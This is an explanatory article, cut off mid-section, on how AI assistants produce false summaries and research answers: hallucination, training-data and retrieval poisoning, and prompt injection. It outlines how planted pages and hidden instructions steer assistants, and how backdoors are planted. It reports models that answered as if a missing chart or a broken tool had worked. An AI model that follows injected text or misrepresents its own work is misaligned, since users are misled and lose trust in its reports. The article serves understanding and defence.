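# Hallucination and data poisoning when AI is used for summarising and research

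## How does an AI assistant produce an answer, and where can falsehood get in?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot answers questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text that composes an answer by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies have added tools that search the web, open pages and attach citations, and many people now use assistants for work that used to require reading. The answers can be false because the model invents something or misreports a text, or because a third party has planted false material in the model's training data or in the sources the assistant searches.

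*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that six in ten read the AI summaries above search results and about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. Using chatbots for news is less common. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 34% of those users ask it for summaries. The Institute's figures come from a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, though not every market got every question.

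### What the model learned

Suppose somebody asks an assistant how TechCorp's third quarter went, and why. TechCorp is a fictional company invented for a worked example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). In the example, a news article reports revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts had expected. The chief executive blames supply-chain trouble in Southeast Asia, and the shares fall 8%. The right answer is therefore that the quarter went badly because of supply-chain trouble.

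Before anyone uses the model, it goes through pretraining. Developers feed it huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust it until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall pattern. It learns facts only to the extent that they affect that pattern.

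Later training turns this text predictor into an assistant. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The model is first trained on a small, high-quality set of ideal answers. People then compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards answers with high predicted scores. People can mark down errors they notice, but the training gives the model no incentive to avoid errors they miss. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that this training gives the model no incentive to be factual.

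Falsehood can enter here through a gap in what the model learned. TechCorp's results may have come out after training ended, or the training text may have mentioned them only once. The model can still produce a convincing sentence about them, because quarterly results all read much alike. OpenAI gives the example of a widely used chatbot that was asked for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation and gave three different answers, all wrong. It also got his birthday wrong. Such errors are called hallucinations, which are plausible, confidently stated falsehoods that a model produces without anyone having misled it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that models also gave wrong answers when they could supply the relevant facts if asked separately, so missing facts are not the whole explanation.

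The second way falsehood can get in is through deliberate training-data poisoning, which means placing false or manipulative material in the text a model learns from, so that the model itself changes. This is conceivable because the training text is too large for anyone to read through. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would need 11 trillion tokens. Some of the text also sits on websites that can change owners between the day a dataset's publisher lists the address and the day a developer downloads the page. The later stages of training are exposed too, because they may draw on contributions from many people. An attacker may want the model to produce a particular falsehood about TechCorp, or to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

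Honest error is a third source of falsehood, distinct from hallucination and data poisoning. Plenty of web pages are wrong because their writers were wrong, and if enough of them repeat the same mistaken figure, the model may well learn it. Nobody planted the figure, and the model didn't invent it. The person reading the answer can't tell the three apart, because the false sentence reads just as fluently in each case.

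### What the assistant looks up

Most assistants can now make up for a gap in training by retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents for the model to use in its answer. The software puts the fetched text next to the user's question, and the model continues the combined text. The model itself doesn't change. This is a real improvement for TechCorp, provided the search finds the right article.

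It may turn up a page on which a careless reporter has swapped the forecast and the result, or one planted by somebody with TechCorp shares to sell. The second case is an example of retrieval poisoning, in which someone plants false information in pages or documents that an assistant looks up while answering. Both pages could contain the same false sentence, but a careless reporter makes one mistake about one company, whereas a person who plants a claim picks the question in advance and can repeat the claim on as many sites as they can afford.

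A page can also contain prompt injection, which is hidden text meant to make an AI system that reads it follow the instructions it contains. This exploits the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, to which NIST traces many security weaknesses of language-model applications. The model receives both the article about TechCorp and the user's request as text. An injected instruction might tell the model to leave out TechCorp's shortfall, whereas a poisoned page would claim that the company beat its forecast. According to NIST, researchers have used hidden instructions to make systems summarise sources wrongly and to suppress sources altogether.

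Terminology varies, which can confuse readers of the security literature. NIST reserves "data poisoning" for attacks on training and classifies the poisoning of a document collection as "indirect prompt injection". It still seems worthwhile to distinguish planted claims from planted instructions. A false claim can mislead an assistant without any instruction, so a filter that removes every command would still let it through.

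### What the model does with a good page

A model can introduce a falsehood even when it has the correct article in front of it. In the simplest case, the user pastes in the article and asks for a summary, so no search is involved. In the example by Liu and colleagues, the summary states that TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion and that the chief executive praised its strong performance despite supply-chain challenges. The summary gives the right revenue and mentions the supply chain, but it reverses the article's main point.

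That is an unfaithful summary, meaning one that contains a statement its source text does not support, even if the statement is true. If the summary had added TechCorp's correct founding date, which the article never mentions, it would still be unfaithful, because a reader would wrongly credit the article with the date. Researchers call an unsupported statement intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

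A deep-research agent strings many such readings together. It runs many searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations, and *Deep Research Agents* (2025) distinguishes it from plain retrieval by its autonomy: the agent plans its own steps and revises the plan as results come in. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the machinery to three actions. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets. A fetch returns the text of one page. After each step the model receives the history so far and picks the next action, until it picks the third one, stop. It then writes the report, which Yu and colleagues express as

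r = f_θ(q, D)

where q is the question, D the pool of documents that the agent has gathered, and θ the parameters that training left inside the model. The small θ is easy to overlook. A report full of links still depends partly on what the model learned before it opened a single page.

The TechCorp report could go wrong in several places. An agent that relies on search snippets may pick up "revenue of $2.1 billion" and never read the forecast. If a positive press release contradicts the article, the agent may follow whichever came up first. And if no page explains the shortfall but the report has a heading for causes, the model may supply the sort of cause that technology companies usually give. It would be filling a gap in its sources the way it fills gaps in what it has learned, but in a document with footnotes. Yu and colleagues found all three patterns in the logs of working agents, and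 they call the last one synthesis hallucination.

An AI assistant can also cite the wrong source for a claim, or make a claim that none of its sources support. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) broke the output of six agents into single claims and checked each cited claim against the documents cited for it. If those didn't support the claim, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They counted the claim as having the wrong citation if they found support there, and as fabricated if they didn't. Depending on the agent, 10 to 15% of claims were fabricated and 7 to 21% had the wrong citation. This suggests that, at least on hard questions, a wrong citation is about as likely as a fabricated claim. The rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because 75 of the 100 queries were chosen for having drawn the most errors from two other agents,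 and the remaining 25 had no answer.

One error can also lead to others. An agent that has misread the article will search for the reasons behind TechCorp's success, and will probably find some on the web. Zhan and colleagues count this among the main mechanisms of failure, although by their measure fewer than 2% of planned steps rested on an earlier falsehood. Both could be right, since one bad early step can affect everything after it.

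### The trouble with the word "hallucination"

People use "hallucination" for nearly everything described so far, and researchers disagree about whether they should. The medical meaning doesn't help much. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a hallucinating patient perceives something without any external stimulus, whereas a language model produces false content in reply to a question.

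The meaning of "hallucination" has changed within computer science. Liu and colleagues trace the term to work on machine translation in 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Research on summaries then used it for statements that the source did not support, even true ones. Later it came to mean false statements about the world. An answer can be a hallucination in one of these last two senses but not the other. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, it replies that he is fictional and has none. That reply is true, but it counts as a hallucination in the sense used for summaries because the passage does not support it.

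Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by stating in advance what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. But if retrieved documents take precedence, an assistant that faithfully repeats a planted page has not hallucinated. That may be the correct judgement of the model, but the user is still misled, which is a good reason to have a separate term for poisoning.

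Other researchers define the term more broadly or more narrowly. Li and colleagues include output that is oversimplified, biased or sycophantic (flattering to the user), and mention "bullshit", a term from philosophy, as an alternative label. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, restrict the term to confident errors, so a model that answers "I'm not sure, but maybe" has not hallucinated even if its guess is wrong. They examined 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Some researchers prefer the word "fabrication" or "confabulation".

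The narrow sense of "hallucination" is more useful for finding out what went wrong with an answer, because an invented fact, a misread article and a planted page need different fixes. The disagreement over definitions also means that two published "hallucination rates" may not measure the same thing.

### Which failures a reader could catch

The one easy way to check a doubtful answer is to open the source it cites. How well that works depends on where the falsehood came in.

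| What went wrong | Needs an adversary? | Still there after the conversation? | Would opening the cited source reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination from a gap in learning | No | Yes, the gap stays in the model, though the invented detail may vary | Yes, if there is a citation: the page is missing or lacks the claim |
| Training-data poisoning | Yes | Yes, in the model | Only if the answer cites a sound page |
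| Honest error on a web page | No | Yes, on the page | No, page and answer agree |
| Retrieval poisoning | Yes | Yes, on the page | No, page and answer agree |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes, on the page | Sometimes: the instruction may be invisible, but a distorted summary will not match the visible text |
| Unfaithful summary | No | No, though a new attempt may repeat it | Yes |
| Wrong citation | No | No, though a new attempt may repeat it | Yes |

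The two rows in which the page and the answer agree are the hardest to check. A reader who opens the planted page about TechCorp finds the claim they came to check, and may well become more confident in it. Only a second source can help, provided it did not copy the first.

It is hard to establish how many people open the source. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. The gap partly reflects low use, because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so regular clickers would make up a little under half of those users. Respondents were describing their own habits and may overstate how often they click. Those who do click through from a chatbot are more likely than search users to be verifying the news or finding out who published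 it.

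## Why do language models invent things when nobody has misled them?

In November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (the Production Guild of Great Britain would have been right), and none of them answered "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) try to explain such answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their argument first appeared as an OpenAI preprint in 2025 and was published in revised form in *Nature* the following April. They claim that learning to predict text leads a model to produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true. They also claim that later training fails to remove these falsehoods because developers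 judge models by tests that give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". The claim about pretraining rests on a theorem, while the claim about tests is an argument about incentives and is easier to dispute.

### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

The theorem compares writing a text with deciding whether a finished text is valid. Kalai and colleagues call the second task the Is-It-Valid problem. It is like an exam in which the examinee marks plausible statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from the same true material as the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random.

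A language model can sit this exam without extra training, because it assigns a probability to every text. The researchers treat a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and as rejected otherwise. Their theorem then sets a minimum for how often the model produces falsehoods when it writes:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

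- err is the probability that a text the model produces is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the exam that the model gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The ratio is usually tiny, since there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model rates above the threshold: δ is the gap between how often the model produces one of them and how often one turns up in the true material.

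The proof has two cases. In the first, the model gives a falsehood a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. That falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the exam, so it counts at least twice as heavily in the model's writing as in the exam. In the second, the model gives some true statements a probability below the threshold. These can't make up much of its output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. But a calibrated model has to produce low-probability texts about as often as they appear in the true material, so falsehoods make up the rest of its low-probability output.

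Suppose, for example, that texts about a certain woman always give her birthday, but none of those texts are in the training data. A model that has learned only what birthdays look like will give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. That is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the exam, so err_iiv is 1/2. There are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, and δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is therefore at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

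A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, and the theorem allows for this through δ. Texts about the woman state a date and this model never does, so δ rises to 1 and the minimum disappears. Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but in the theorem it means only that the model's output resembles the true material in one respect. By that standard, a model that honestly declines to answer is badly calibrated.

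The argument then depends on whether pretraining keeps δ small. There is good reason to expect this, because pretraining minimises a loss that grows whenever the model gives a low probability to the text that actually occurs. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to texts above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by a single factor would reduce the loss, and training should already have found that improvement. OpenAI's preprint adds some evidence from GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its success rate after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

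### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn to tell valid from invalid cases. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

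The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are species that appear there only once, then roughly a fifth of her next sightings will be species she has never recorded. In the supplementary proof, a model may remember every date in its training text perfectly, so the result does not mean that models forget what they have seen only once. Its errors are about people whose birthdays were not in that text, and the one-off facts indicate how many such people there are.

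The full result contains some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions allows (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The term with N matters more than the popular "20% means 20%" version suggests. With a million examples it takes off about 12 percentage points, which leaves a minimum of about 8%. With a hundred million it takes off 1.5 points, which leaves 18%. The same theorem shows that a perfectly calibrated method exists whose error rate hardly exceeds sr, so for large N the estimate is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

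Both percentages are weighted by how often each person comes up, so Einstein's birthday counts every time a text mentions it. Someone who asks an assistant mainly about obscure people should therefore expect a higher error rate than the formula gives. Questions about capital cities should produce almost no errors, because training texts repeat those facts so often.

In simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once, as predicted. They also tested the role of δ by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, to make models less calibrated. This halved hallucination in some cases. These were small, controlled set-ups, and nobody can easily count one-off facts in the trillions of tokens used to train a commercial model.

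The result also leaves out made-up references, which matter a great deal to anyone doing research. Authors publicise their work, so an article's title tends to appear on several websites and in other people's bibliographies, and few titles should be one-offs. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their main theorem covers such cases too, because a poor model also does badly on the Is-It-Valid exam, but it gives no independent way to predict how badly.

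Counting letters is a clearer example of an error caused by a poor model, not by gaps in the training text. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. OpenAI explains that the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.

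### Why tests reward guessing

Later training has made confident falsehoods rarer but has not eliminated them. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining ones to how developers compare models. Most of the influential tests mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for answering "I don't know" or asking for more information.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Under plain accuracy a guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, abstaining still earns 0 but the guess now earns

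0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−3) = −1.8

If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9. Plain accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour one that guesses over one that declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. O4-mini would rank first on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's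 lower accuracy had come from declining to answer.

Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this with SimpleQA, the benchmark they introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and describe the ideal model as one that skips questions it isn't confident about. People often quote only the accuracy figure anyway. Kalai and colleagues also examined ten prominent benchmarks from four leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chat replies from 1 to 10. Its rubric would probably give "I don't know" a 3 or 4, but a fair answer with some hallucinations a 5 or 6.

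This establishes that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit the theory well. OpenAI released it even though it declines most SimpleQA questions, which lowered its headline accuracy, so developers can resist the pressure to score well on leaderboards. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 already uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for every error. Benchmarks also aren't the only pressure, since human raters overlook some errors. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. That doesn't affect the theorem, but an explanation that blames the whole field's tests is convenient for a company that builds the models.

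Some outside evidence fits the incentive account. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models did better than ordinary models on complex tasks, but could hallucinate more on simple ones and had more trouble declining unanswerable questions. One would expect this if developers trained them mostly by rewarding correct final answers, though there could be other causes.

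### What happened when the models knew the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rules in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. They want this added to established benchmarks because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

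They tried it in February 2026 with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring (a closed rubric). They then added an instruction that offered credit for abstaining, equivalent to an error penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. In each condition, they compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the average score per question, first without and then with the safeguard.

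| Model | Scoring not stated, errors cost 0 | Scoring not stated, errors cost 1 | Scoring stated, errors cost 0 | Scoring stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

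The check reduced errors much more than it reduced correct answers. Subtracting the second column of scores from the first gives the error rate, which fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, because accuracy fell for every model.

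With the scoring stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Stating a penalty of 1 point also helped without the check, most of all for Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models still answered far too often when they should have declined. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Faulty questions can't explain these negative scores, because OpenAI estimates in *Introducing SimpleQA* that about 3% of the dataset is wrong, which at a penalty of 9 would lower a flawless model's score to roughly 0.7.

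The gain of 0.01 to 0.02 points at zero penalty came from a different check. Abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain therefore doesn't measure the effect of a safeguard that makes models abstain. More importantly, nobody trained a model in this experiment. It shows that open rubrics would stop penalising developers for a particular safeguard, but not whether developers would respond by building more reliable assistants.

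Ordinary users don't announce penalties either, and Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics, which leave the penalties unstated, are closer to real use. An assistant has to infer that a mistake about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold and still misjudge the stakes when nobody states one.

### How far the theorem reaches

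The theorem assumes training text without errors. This makes the conclusion stronger, since real text contains mistakes that a model can learn in addition to those it invents. The result on one-off facts also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real facts are often related. Someone's school year, for instance, narrows down their date of birth, and a model that uses such clues could do better than the formula allows.

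The theorem is useless as it stands for questions with few possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1, which cancels out any errors the model makes in the exam. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. The framework also treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a biography of somebody who never existed.

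A more serious limit is that the theorem applies to models straight after pretraining, before they are trained to be assistants. Vempala, one of the four authors, said in a talk in December 2025 that there is no reason in principle why later training could not reduce hallucination to zero. The theorem therefore explains where the tendency comes from, but it sets no minimum error rate for ChatGPT or Claude.

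The theorem also explains little about errors in summaries. Its general form covers prompts, including one that contains the article about TechCorp's third quarter and asks for a summary. If any summary with an unsupported statement counts as an error, the inequality still holds as long as the training examples contain only faithful summaries. But the number of one-off facts is irrelevant when the article supplies the facts. That leaves err_iiv, the model's failure to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. A good model might bring this close to zero for a short news article, so the theorem gives no reason why a model should report TechCorp's shortfall as a success.

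An older explanation fits that case better. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) cites studies in which models favoured nearby words and neglected the wider context. A model that has just written "TechCorp exceeded" may be influenced more by those words than by a figure several paragraphs back. The models in those studies are now several generations old, so the effect may be weaker today.

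The argument about guessing is more relevant to research with web search. OpenAI notes that searching reduces hallucination, but if a test gives no credit for abstaining, guessing still scores better whenever the search finds no good answer. This could help explain synthesis hallucination in deep-research agents, since a grader who values completeness would mark down a report that left a section empty.

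### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers have argued that language models will always hallucinate, including Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) and Xu and colleagues in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). What such proofs establish depends heavily on how they define hallucination. Kalai and Vempala's framework has no notion of truth apart from the training source, according to *Innovation* (2026), which builds on it. In this framework, a fact is a statement that the source can contain, and a model hallucinates if it gives any probability to a statement outside the source. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out, even if it did so only once in a billion answers.

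OpenAI's preprint gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, will never hallucinate. It will also be a poor assistant, and other theoretical work cited in the preprint explains why. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The two positions are compatible because an assistant can avoid hallucination by answering less, though the proofs do not show how much less.

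The same applies to problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. A model asked to decrypt a well-encrypted message can't give the right answer, but it can reply that it is unable to.

### How a model can be wrong about what it knows

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. The blog post *Why AI models hallucinate* describes research that traced such a signal inside Claude. A circuit that is active by default makes the model reply that it has too little information. When a question concerns something the model has learned a lot about, a "known entity" feature suppresses that circuit and the model answers. Hallucination can occur when Claude recognises a name but has learned little about the person, because the feature may still suppress the circuit. The researchers could cause hallucinations by manipulating these circuits. The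 post is a second-hand account of work on one company's model, so it is weak evidence about assistants in general.

If the finding holds up, it fills a gap in the statistical account. Kalai and colleagues show that a model has to depart from its training text to abstain, and a default refusal is one way to do that. The finding also suggests when this refusal mechanism fails. A person's name may appear in thousands of documents and their birthday in one or none, so recognising the name is a poor guide to whether the model has learned the date.

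A different problem arises when the model does have the fact. Hu and colleagues argue that a frequent association can win out over a rarer one that the question calls for. They model an answer as a weighted average,

P(y|z) = Σ P(k,t|z) · P(y|z;k,t)

where z is the prompt, y the answer, k a salient cue in the prompt, and t the task that the model associates with that cue. The sum runs over all pairs of cues and tasks. If the training text contained one pair far more often than the others, that pair gets a large weight, and its answer can dominate even when the prompt rules it out.

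To test this, the researchers wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that excluded one of them. On 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many errors came from models that had learned the relevant fact. A second set of 500 questions concerned everyday choices in which one option is tempting but physically or practically impossible. Such a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini got 18 wrong, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. All these questions were designed to cause errors, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

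The experiments are more convincing than the theory behind them. Hu and colleagues assume that once the prompt has suggested two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative weight. That assumption alone nearly guarantees that the more frequent association wins. Taken strictly, it would also mean that the decisive fact makes no difference, yet every model picked the right scientist well over half the time. Frequency seems to influence the answer without determining it.

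Rewarding abstention may not prevent these errors. A penalty for wrong answers can deter a model from guessing only if something in the model registers that it is guessing, and a model that follows a strong association may show no sign of doubt. Results from the open-rubric experiment suggest that stable errors are common. An answer passes the consistency check only if the model judges that it has given the same one twice, and two blind guesses at a birthday would match about once in 365 attempts. Yet about a third of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed, as did about two thirds of those made by Claude Opus 4.5. Repetition does not prove confidence, however, because some questions may have had only a few plausible answers and a model can be biased towards one guess.

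## How often are AI summaries and answers wrong?

Published failure rates for AI assistants range from under 10% to 90%. Much of that spread arises because researchers ask different questions, count different things as errors and divide by different totals. Errors are easiest to judge in a summary of a text that the user has supplied, because anyone can compare the two.

### Summaries of a supplied text

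A summary can go wrong through invention (adding something the source lacks), omission, overgeneralisation or misattribution. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study of answers about the news, has examples of invention and misattribution. When the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's bin men had gone on strike, the answer quoted a city council spokesperson, but BBC journalists could not find the quotation in the cited article or anywhere else. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited had correctly attributed the words to his economy minister.

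Overgeneralisation stretches a claim beyond its evidence. If a drug helped 60% of the patients in one trial, "the drug helps patients" is an overgeneralisation. A summary can also mislead by omission, even if every statement in it is true. A summary of the TechCorp article could report revenue of $2.1 billion but leave out the $2.3 billion that analysts had expected, so the reader wouldn't learn that it was a bad quarter. A summary whose only fault is omission will pass a faithfulness test that checks each of its statements against the source.

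Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured overgeneralisation. They gave ten models 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and 100 full articles about clinical studies. Some models summarised the same texts several times under different instructions, which produced 4,900 summaries in all. The researchers then looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

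- It drops a quantity, so that a finding about some of the participants becomes a finding about a whole category of people.
- It moves from the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment reduced symptoms" becomes "the treatment reduces symptoms".
- It turns a finding into advice, so that a therapy that helped patients becomes one that doctors should recommend.

The first was the most common. Summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the abstracts themselves. Models differed widely. LLaMA 3.3 70B produced 69 to 73 more broad conclusions per 100 texts than the originals, depending on the instruction, and ChatGPT-4o produced 45 to 60 more. Summaries from three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals on this measure.

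Asking for accuracy didn't help. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |

All three models did worst when the user asked for accuracy. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, helped. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. But people using an ordinary chat window usually can't change this setting.

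Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts who summarise clinical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries were significantly broader than the articles, while the experts' were not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The researchers describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference in probability, because odds grow faster than probabilities. For instance, ChatGPT-4o's rise from 20% to 65% in the table is a little over threefold in probability but more than sevenfold in odds.

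The standard is also strict, because Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original wording as correct and did not ask whether the evidence justified a broader claim. Some changes of tense are surely harmless. They tested their newest models in March 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The comparison with human experts is still hard to dismiss, because people who summarise for a living face the same pressure to be brief and kept the qualifications.

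### Files that never arrived

When an upload fails or the user forgets the attachment, an AI assistant sometimes analyses the missing file anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, reports a test of this behaviour. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, so the right response to every question was to point out that there was no chart. OpenAI's o3 model answered as if it had one 87% of the time. For gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, the rate was 9%.

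OpenAI ran a similar test on web research. It disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes, then asked questions that required it. O3 gave a misleading response in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. OpenAI classifies both results as "deception", meaning that the answer misrepresents what the model did, whether or not there was any intention to mislead. For a user who wanted a summary, the effect is the same as that of any other hallucination.

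The improvement is real but may not extend to unanswerable questions in general. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing images and broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them, so the tests closely resembled the training. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of unanswerable or badly posed questions, the share that the model recognised as such rose only from 44% to 53%.

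The harm such an answer does depends on who is asking. Someone with the chart in front of them will notice if the AI describes the wrong one, but someone who asked for a summary because they had no time to read the report may not notice the error.

### Answers about the news

In ordinary use, the assistant has to find its own sources, which creates more opportunities for error. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the most extensive test of this. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. They took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not choose them to cause errors.

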